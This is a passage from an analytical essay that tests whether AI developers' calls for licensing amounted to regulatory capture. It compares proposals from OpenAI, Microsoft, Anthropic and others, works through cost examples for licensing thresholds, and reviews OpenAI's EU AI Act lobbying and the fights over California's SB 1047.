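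As an example, they suggested that a rule might cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. A developer can tell before training whether it will cross this threshold, and because computing power is expensive, a developer that crosses it can probably afford to comply. Like Altman, the authors suggested that the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved. Lowering it would keep dangerous models covered, but the developers newly covered would have less money and so be less likely to be able to afford compliance.

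They also described an option to regulate only models expected to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. The leading developer would pay to establish what was safe, and newcomers could then match an approved model without a licence. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would therefore be unlikely to choose this option.

The paper also includes warnings about capture. The authors wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, that licensing could concentrate power in the companies holding the licences, and that regulators who rely on industry for expertise may come to share its views. They recommended subsidies for smaller developers, waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before the proposals took effect. People trying to capture a regulator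 don't usually publish ways to prevent it, so these recommendations are some evidence of the authors' good faith. They are much weaker evidence of their employers' good faith, because a company can let its researchers write a careful paper while its lobbyists ask for something else.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing at the top of a one-page outline of a proposed law. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to manage their risks and data, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules meant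 to prevent capture. The senators didn't spell out a power to refuse or withdraw a licence, though the conditions would be hard to enforce without one.

The senators' outline was tougher than Altman's plan on both OpenAI and small companies. It mentioned GPT-4, so OpenAI would have needed a licence for the kind of product it was already selling, whereas Altman's plan would not have covered that model. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. Their outline had no minimum size, so a start-up selling facial recognition would have needed a licence too.

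| | Microsoft's blueprint | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Blumenthal–Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developers of highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | Anyone widely deploying a frontier model, and perhaps anyone developing one | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses |
| Threshold | Computing power at first, capabilities later; no figure | 10^26 operations, as an example | None |
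| Who tests | The developer and outside experts | The developer, with outside auditors and testers | The developer, with audits by the oversight body |
| Who can refuse | A new agency | A government regulator, left unspecified | The oversight body, by implication |

Smith testified at the senators' hearing that month, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*. Microsoft noted in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework embraced many of the principles it favoured. Its approval is better evidence of sincerity than the blueprint, because the framework named GPT-4, which Microsoft was selling, although the company risked little by approving of a one-page outline.

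Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. A year later AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. By December 2026 Congress had not created a licensing agency for AI.

Microsoft seems never to have renounced its licensing proposal, but by 2026 the proposal was dormant. In November 2024 Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, signed a joint statement on AI policy with Ben Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen, who had said that big companies wanted a government-protected cartel. The statement called for regulation to concentrate on people who misuse AI and to avoid new barriers for businesses. When Smith testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he talked mostly about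 infrastructure, skills and exports.

That is awkward for Microsoft, because Smith wrote in 2023 that licensing would "only become more important" as models grew more capable. Models have since become much more capable, but regulation has become politically unpopular. A company might reasonably drop a proposal with no chance of passing, whether it had wanted safety or protection from competitors. But the mixed hypothesis predicted that companies would keep supporting regulation after it became unpopular, and Microsoft stopped supporting licensing, at least in public.

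### What the other developers wanted

Anthropic came close to asking for pre-release approval in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), though the recommendations summarised at the start don't include a licence. The comment responded to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, which was collecting views in June 2023 on how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic recommended compulsory testing by outsiders before release and confidential registration of large training runs before they begin. It suggested 10^26 operations as a plausible threshold for registration, but argued that regulators should eventually look at what a model can do rather than its size. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review the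 model.

In July, Amodei (2023) went a little further in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, telling the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests during development and again before release. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to oversee the tests. He never used the word "licence", but his proposal amounted to pre-release approval. He also accepted that the tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

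His choice of agency made the proposal weaker than it sounds. NIST writes standards but has little power to enforce them, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* noted. The tests also depended on the companies. Anthropic told the NTIA that the people skilled at drawing dangerous behaviour out of models worked almost exclusively at private AI labs, and that outside auditors still relied heavily on them. It acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested exchanging staff between companies and auditors. Such exchanges would spread the expertise, but they also tend to make regulators friendly with the companies they regulate.

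The two scientists who testified beside Amodei were more willing than he was to speak of licensing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Yoshua Bengio called for licences for people and organisations, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency.

Google opposed a new agency. Its NTIA comment, quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach", with NIST as the hub advising the existing regulators of banking, medicine and other industries. Google's *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* noted that there is no "Department of Engines" either. Google had as much money and expertise as anybody to comply with a licence, so its opposition contradicts the theory that every rich developer wants licensing in order to keep out competitors. Google may have preferred regulators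 it already knew. Meanwhile, two of its DeepMind researchers co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Meta opposed special licences, at least for the time being. The Technology 202 (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said nobody thought the company's LLaMA models were close to the kind that "might require some specialized regulatory licensing treatment". Altman also thought existing models didn't need a licence, but he and Meta disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive, and about openness. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told senators that open models made AI safer because more people could find the flaws, though he accepted that not every model should be open. He praised the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. He also hoped that a whole industry would build on one open model, which Meta was well placed to supply.

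*Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Altman again asked for licensing at a closed meeting organised by Senator Chuck Schumer that September, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said it would stifle innovation. So in 2023 the developers clearly in favour of licences were OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and ran its computers, so their support was closer to one endorsement than two. The industry did not campaign jointly for licensing, and anyone who alleges capture has to specify which company was responsible.

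### How a rule can favour incumbents without anyone intending it

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the basic mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that wants to drive rivals out by cutting prices has to lose money first and hope to earn it back later. Raising the rivals' costs works sooner. They sell less, the market price goes up, and the company gains even if nobody leaves the market. It can gain even if its own costs rise, provided the price rises by more. Roughly, if its sales hold steady,

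gain = (rise in price − rise in own cost per unit) × units sold

If a safety rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals' cost per unit, and the market price rises by $3, the large company makes an extra $2 on every unit. Salop and Scheffman were writing about companies that do this on purpose, but the company gains the same amount if a legislator passed the rule for excellent reasons and without the company's involvement.

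Most of the cost of licensing an AI model comes once per model and doesn't depend on how many people use it. It therefore has little direct effect on prices, but it can determine who enters the market. The burden depends on how large the cost is relative to what a developer has to spend.

The best-studied recent case in technology is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. Concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 per cent because websites were more likely to drop small ones, and Google and Facebook had gained relative share. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues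 studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

Large technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR, so this is a fairly clear case of a law that helped some of the companies that resisted it. But I would not treat it as strong evidence about AI.

Johnson and his co-authors found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though they lasted among advertising suppliers. The GDPR also applied to businesses of almost every size, whereas a frontier licence with a high threshold would apply to only a few.

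### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a licence costs every developer $5 million in tests, audits and lawyers, whatever the size of its model. One developer has a training budget of $5 million, another $100 million and a third $1 billion. (The middle figure is about what Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee it cost to train a large model in 2023.) With no threshold, the licence adds

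$5m ÷ $5m = 100 per cent

$5m ÷ $100m = 5 per cent

$5m ÷ $1,000m = 0.5 per cent

to their budgets. The smallest developer is probably finished, and the largest will barely notice.

Suppose the rules exempted every model that costs less than $100 million to train, the threshold in a 2024 California bill. The smallest developer would pay nothing. The other two would pay the same as before, and the one with $100 million would still pay ten times as large a share of its budget as the largest. It would also have a good reason to spend $99 million instead, to qualify for the exemption.

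Finally, suppose the regulator takes six months to approve each model. If both developers pay 10 per cent a year for capital, the delay costs each of them 5 per cent of its training budget. Suppose also that the $100 million developer has nothing else to sell and spends $5 million a month on staff and computers while it waits, which adds $30 million. The largest developer pays its staff from sales of its previous model.

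| Added cost, and share of training budget | $5m budget | $100m budget | $1bn budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | $5m (100%) | $5m (5%) | $5m (0.5%) |
| Threshold at $100m | None | $5m (5%) | $5m (0.5%) |
| Threshold and six-month delay | None | $40m (40%) | $55m (5.5%) |

The delay costs far more than the paperwork. The largest developer would lose more dollars, but the challenger might not survive. This result depends heavily on the $30 million. If the challenger already had a product that covered its wages, its total would fall to $10 million, or 10 per cent. Its staff might also do useful work on the next model while they waited.

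Delay also makes a model outdated. Amodei told the Senate that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient annually. Together, those rates imply growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 2.4 to 4.5 times in six months. A model that was level with the frontier when its developer finished training it could be well behind by the time it went on sale. If the leader's new models have to wait just as long, the challenger falls no further behind, but the leader can keep selling its old model without competition from the challenger's new one. If the leader gets faster approvals because it knows the regulator's staff, the delay becomes a real barrier to competition. A fixed deadline for decisions would do more for competition than a discount on the fee.

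The threshold would therefore mostly protect start-ups, as Altman said it would. The common complaint that licensing would put two-person companies out of business is right about the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, but wrong about any scheme with a high threshold. Under a high threshold, the burden falls on well-funded challengers just behind the leaders. Anthropic was arguably one of these in 2023, yet it asked for compulsory tests. That is modest evidence of sincerity, since the tests would have cost it proportionally more than they would have cost Google, although Anthropic was already doing many of them.

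The table leaves out a problem for open-weight developers. They might be able to raise the $5 million, but they cannot keep a published model inside a licensed data centre, and they cannot easily recover the cost by charging for a model that anyone can run for free. This also affects start-ups below the threshold, because a company with $5 million often builds on somebody else's open model. Its exemption is worth much less if nobody is allowed to publish a good one.

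The effect on foreign rivals depends on what triggers the licence. If it applied only to training in the United States, a foreign developer would avoid the cost and the wait, and American licence holders would be at a disadvantage. *Frontier AI Regulation* preferred rules about which models people in a country can use, wherever the developer trained them. A foreign company selling to Americans would then bear the same costs as American developers. Open weights published abroad would be much harder to keep out, so a strict American licence could suppress American open-weight models and leave users with foreign ones.

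### Regulating companies instead of models

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which proposed a way to avoid some of these problems. It suggested that the law should target large companies at the frontier instead of individual models. The law might cover companies whose total annual spending on AI research and development reaches a level such as $1 billion. *Frontier AI Regulation* had mentioned in a footnote that governments could license either the activity or the entity, but most of the debate in 2023 was about models.

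Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the computing power used in training was becoming a worse guide to danger, partly because developers had learned to improve models by letting them compute longer while answering. They also thought that many of the risks came from how a company behaved as a whole, including how it protected its models from theft and what it did with them before release. Their trigger could be used just as well without licences, to determine which companies must publish a safety plan or admit an auditor. A California law passed later that year used company revenue in a similar way, alongside a computing threshold.

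In the worked example, a company with one $100 million model and not much else would fall below a $1 billion line and pay nothing, with or without the delay. By the time it grew enough to cross the line, a $5 million compliance cost would be at most 0.5 per cent of its research spending. The exemption therefore removes most of the barrier to smaller competitors, but it also removes some of the protection, because a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape the rule. That gap should worry people who support licensing because they fear what models can do. The exemption would also make the rule of little use to a company that wanted licences to hold back its challengers, since the rule would bind that company and exempt most of them.

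## OpenAI's private lobbying on the EU AI Act

In 2023, while Altman was asking the Senate for a licensing agency, the European Union was close to finishing a binding law, the AI Act. Five weeks after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 to make the draft less strict. TIME magazine had obtained documents about the lobbying from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom of information requests. They include the full text of OpenAI's requests, so readers can compare them with the final law.

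### The label OpenAI wanted to avoid

The Act divides AI systems into four classes of risk, mostly according to what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of each. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Chatbots and deepfakes are in the next class down, and their makers have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The law adds no rules for the lowest class, which includes spam filters and video games.

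Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess and reduce its risks, train it on good data, make it keep logs, document how it works and provide for human oversight. For most uses the company checks its own compliance, so the requirements are less strict than a licence would be. They are still a heavy burden for a product with thousands of uses.

The Commission had planned the law around products with a known purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that in its 2020 white paper, the Commission judged risk by sector and intended use. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, had no single intended use. It could write a birthday poem or help reject a job applicant. Legislators had to decide whether the high-risk rules should apply to the developer of such a model or only to the company that put it to a risky use.

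The second option suits developers but shifts the work of compliance to others. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, that small businesses building on these systems might find compliance too costly or even impossible.

### The four requests

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper, in which it welcomed the Act in general and argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It then made four main requests.

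OpenAI's first proposal concerned a draft from the French government, then chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting developers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

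This is a good objection, and someone who distrusted OpenAI could have made it too. But the suggested wording described what OpenAI already did. It sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, so it could vet customers and cut off abusers. The wording might have given OpenAI a small advantage over open-weight developers, though nothing in the paper suggests this was the aim.

OpenAI also opposed an amendment in Parliament that would have made a system high-risk if its text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", a description that fits almost any competent chatbot. OpenAI preferred to rely on the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI. Its third request was to let developers make safety fixes without a new assessment, provided they reversed any fix that turned out to do harm.

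Finally, OpenAI asked for narrower definitions in employment and education. It accepted that a system that makes hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but wanted to exclude tools that draft job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit. The paper also supported a fast procedure for adding new high-risk uses to the list, which could have increased the company's burdens.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
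|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems whose developers rule out high-risk uses and work against misuse | No automatic high-risk label, but separate binding duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop the clause on human-seeming text | Dropped; disclosure duties remain |
| Let safety fixes skip a new assessment | No general exemption for safety fixes |
| Exclude drafting job descriptions and exam questions | Exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence decisions |

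The resemblance is closest in the last row. OpenAI had asked the EU to focus on uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page includes the exemption for systems "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance lists as exempt a tool that generates questions educators can use to assess whether a student is ready for a course, which is close to OpenAI's own example. However, OpenAI's suggested wording on employment removed the mention of advertising vacancies, while the Commission still counts a system that targets job advertisements at particular people as high-risk.

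"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo after Parliament approved its version in June 2023. She was right about the clause on human-seeming text. OpenAI also avoided the label for general-purpose models, but the Act still regulates them. All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that *Frontier AI Regulation* gave as an example.

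### Altman's remarks about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. According to TIME, his main concern was the high-risk label, which the draft might have applied to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered. He told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it was going to be pulled back.

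Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, replied that the rules protected citizens and were not negotiable. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that, two days after his original remark, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

Altman's threat to leave the EU is weak evidence of anything, since any company would have to stop selling a product it could not sell legally. His objection to the high-risk label is more informative, because he had just proposed licences that would have spared GPT-4 and was now opposing a rule that might have covered it. The objection is consistent with what he told the senators, and he made it openly, to reporters. Most of the private lobbying on record dates from 2022, before he had asked the Senate for anything.

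### Whether the lobbying changed the law

The order of events suggests that OpenAI's paper had little influence, since OpenAI was losing the main argument six months after making its case. Late in 2022, after receiving the paper, the Council still proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, though it left the details for later. In March 2023, the two members leading Parliament's work proposed a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT that write complex text without human oversight. Fortune reported that month that Parliament and the Council roughly agreed on regulating general-purpose AI.

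Between March and June, Parliament dropped the automatic label and created separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the change to the industry. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. March was the busiest month, with 67. OpenAI had seven of these 277 meetings, or about 2.5 per cent, and Google and Microsoft had far more.

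Both of those companies had already argued that the burden should fall on whoever used a model in a risky way. In the same month as OpenAI's paper, the software trade association BSA joined other industry groups in asking legislators to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act entirely, in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). The following month, the US government objected that the proposed duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). EU officials would have heard much the same case from larger companies and the US government even if OpenAI had never written to them.

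Legislators also had their own reasons to reconsider. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the success of ChatGPT took them by surprise, and a law built around intended uses was an awkward way to regulate it. Lobbying by the industry as a whole probably contributed to the change, but counts of meetings can't show what Parliament would have done without them. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the documents establish that OpenAI intended to influence the law and acted on that intent, but not that it caused an appreciable part of the shift or that the shift harmed the public.

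French and German opposition can't explain what Parliament did in June, because most of it came later. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the two countries and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models under pressure from national AI companies. Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the three governments wanted codes of conduct that initially carried no sanctions. France hoped that a new company, Mistral, would build a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. The final Act still imposed binding duties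 on these models. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France had itself drafted the articles on general-purpose systems that OpenAI objected to.

The documents are more awkward for Microsoft than for OpenAI. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed licences that required testing by outside experts. According to papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, Microsoft asked EU governments that September to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models, and to exempt models that were not on the market. Outside testing was part of Microsoft's own plan, so it is hard to call it a poor fit. Microsoft could answer that it wanted such testing only for the most capable models, and in October it did ask the EU to regulate only those. Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models, which was at least consistent with its public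 opposition to a new agency.

### Double standard or poor fit

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone suggested making those measures a legal minimum. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's suggested wording made checks for misuse a condition of the exemption, although it did not require anyone outside the company to verify them.

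OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022 and that it had commented on the draft at the time, based on its experience with GPT-3. It said that both the Act and the technology had changed considerably since. A spokesperson said that OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models. This limited defence is plausible, because GPT-3 was not going to cause a catastrophe and the clause on human-seeming text was badly written.

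But if OpenAI already wanted strict rules for more capable models, it missed an obvious chance to ask for them. In its paper, OpenAI agreed that powerful AI will need oversight from outside the industry, but it did not propose capability tests, outside audits or a threshold, all of which Altman requested eight months later. A Commission official said of the June meeting that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Perhaps the company thought a product safety law was the wrong place for such rules, but if it had been badly frightened of its future models, it would probably have raised the subject anyway.

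This case bears on the rival predictions about private lobbying and about reactions to concrete bills, and it counts against the simple moat theory. The high-risk label would have imposed large fixed costs on every developer of general-purpose models, and European start-ups complained that they could not afford even the lighter duties that replaced it. A company looking for a moat should have welcomed the label. OpenAI instead asked for relief that its competitors would share, and the cost would have fallen on the businesses that used their models. If this was capture, it was the corrosive kind, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them.

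The lobbying is also mild evidence against the theory that OpenAI acted only out of concern for safety. Every main request would have reduced the company's own duties, as the mixed hypothesis predicts. The evidence is only mild because the requests all come from one document and some were right on the merits.

### The code of practice and the delayed rules

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose home governments had fought binding rules two years before. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the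 safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricted innovation.

Signing the code added fairly little to these companies' obligations, because the Act also binds companies that refuse to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI described the code as a practical way to meet the rules and expand in Europe, and Google signed while warning that the code and the Act could slow AI development there. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's is still some evidence, because the code's safety chapter covers testing similar to what Altman had asked the Senate to require. However, the Act does not require approval before release, so accepting it is not the same as accepting a licence.

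Companies have since pressed for changes to both parts of the law. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, has asked the Commission to revise the threshold for systemic risk and to weigh the benefits of AI explicitly against its dangers. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses were also worried that the high-risk rules would start in August 2026 without enough standards or guidance. Their concern was justified, because the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

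In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and as of December 2026 they have applied for 16 months. The high-risk requirements that OpenAI tried to avoid in 2022 do not yet bind the makers of stand-alone systems.

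## The fights over California's frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most expensive AI models from causing a catastrophe. It would not have required developers to get a licence to train or release a model. It is still a test of the capture charge, because it would have imposed binding rules on the largest developers and both houses of the California legislature passed it. Companies that had asked Congress for regulation in general terms now had to take a position on a specific 26-page bill.

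### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) somebody else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation unless the legislature changed them. A model that cost less to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it was.

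Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety plan and publish it, leaving out trade secrets. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage.

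Before release, the developer had to run the tests and add safeguards. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer judged that risk itself and had until 30 days after release to send the state a signed statement. It then had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

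The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Financial penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers, so the leading companies' practices would have influenced the legal standard.

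A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on thresholds and audits, but it would have had no power to block a model. One seat would have gone to someone from the AI industry and one to someone from the open-source community, but no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

An earlier draft came closer to licensing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. An auditor could therefore have kept a model off the market by withholding the certificate. The committee insisted that the requirement was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime", which is true in the sense that the state would not have issued the certificates itself. By August,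 legislators had removed the certificate requirement and the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have accredited the auditors. They had also removed the threat of perjury charges and softened the developer's main duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care".

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic had requested many of these changes. In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators adopted all its amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over the content of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, but otherwise to leave the content to them. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor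 plan had contributed to it.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its leaders had spent months on its own safety policy and then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse. This argument is reasonable, but a year earlier Amodei had told the US Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before release. Liability is also a poor deterrent in the worst cases, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

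Some of Anthropic's requests were the opposite of what a company trying to shut out competitors would want. It asked that the state be able to raise the computing threshold, which would have exempted more challengers over time, and it did not ask for a power to lower it. Other requests would have reduced its own obligations, such as 15 days to report an incident and narrower protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic also wanted to delete a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. It said the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes, which was true, but the rule was also one of the few parts of the bill designed to protect smaller companies from large ones.

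On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said Anthropic was not certain of this. He called the burden feasible for companies like his and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

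### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government, which has the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, should set the rules for frontier models. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. He said OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development and deployment.

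Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. Kwon objected to having state bodies enforce safety plans, but he did not say that any particular duty was too costly or badly designed.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's request to Congress for a federal agency. But under its own terms, the bill would give way to any federal law that overrode it, so OpenAI could have supported it as a stopgap. Anthropic supported state action for roughly this reason, because it doubted that Congress would act in time. Kwon's letter also listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, but did not mention licensing. Those bills would have supported research and education and given a legal footing to the US AI Safety Institute,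 a government testing body that relied on companies' cooperation.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, answered the next day. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) said that developers including OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the bill would force them to show the public they were keeping those promises. It also pointed out that OpenAI had talked of leaving the EU over the AI Act and then stayed. Both men had lost trust in OpenAI, so they weren't neutral, but anyone could check their point about the voluntary commitments. If they were right, OpenAI objected more to outside enforcement than to the cost of the safety work.

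### The other companies

In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* quoted Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. LAist also counted Microsoft among the opponents, although Microsoft's Brad Smith had proposed something similar to one of the bill's requirements in 2023. That requirement would have made cloud companies check the identity and purpose of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

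Meta's complaint about open models had some merit. Under the June draft, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless whoever retrained it used 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly committee doubted that fine-tuning could use that much computation. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for GPT-4's training data, though it warned that the leak might be unreliable. OpenAI said its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On these figures, a stranger could alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the original data, and the original developer would still have been responsible. The later standard of reasonable care eased this problem, but open-weight developers would still have faced more legal risk than closed ones.

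Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the capture argument in a letter dated 2 August, before the last amendments. It said large companies had "armies of lawyers" for this kind of work while start-ups would need expensive outside counsel, and that the bill favoured closed models. It also called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless, because several start-ups it had funded had raised well over that amount to train models. The firm was evidently worried about well-funded challengers close to the threshold.

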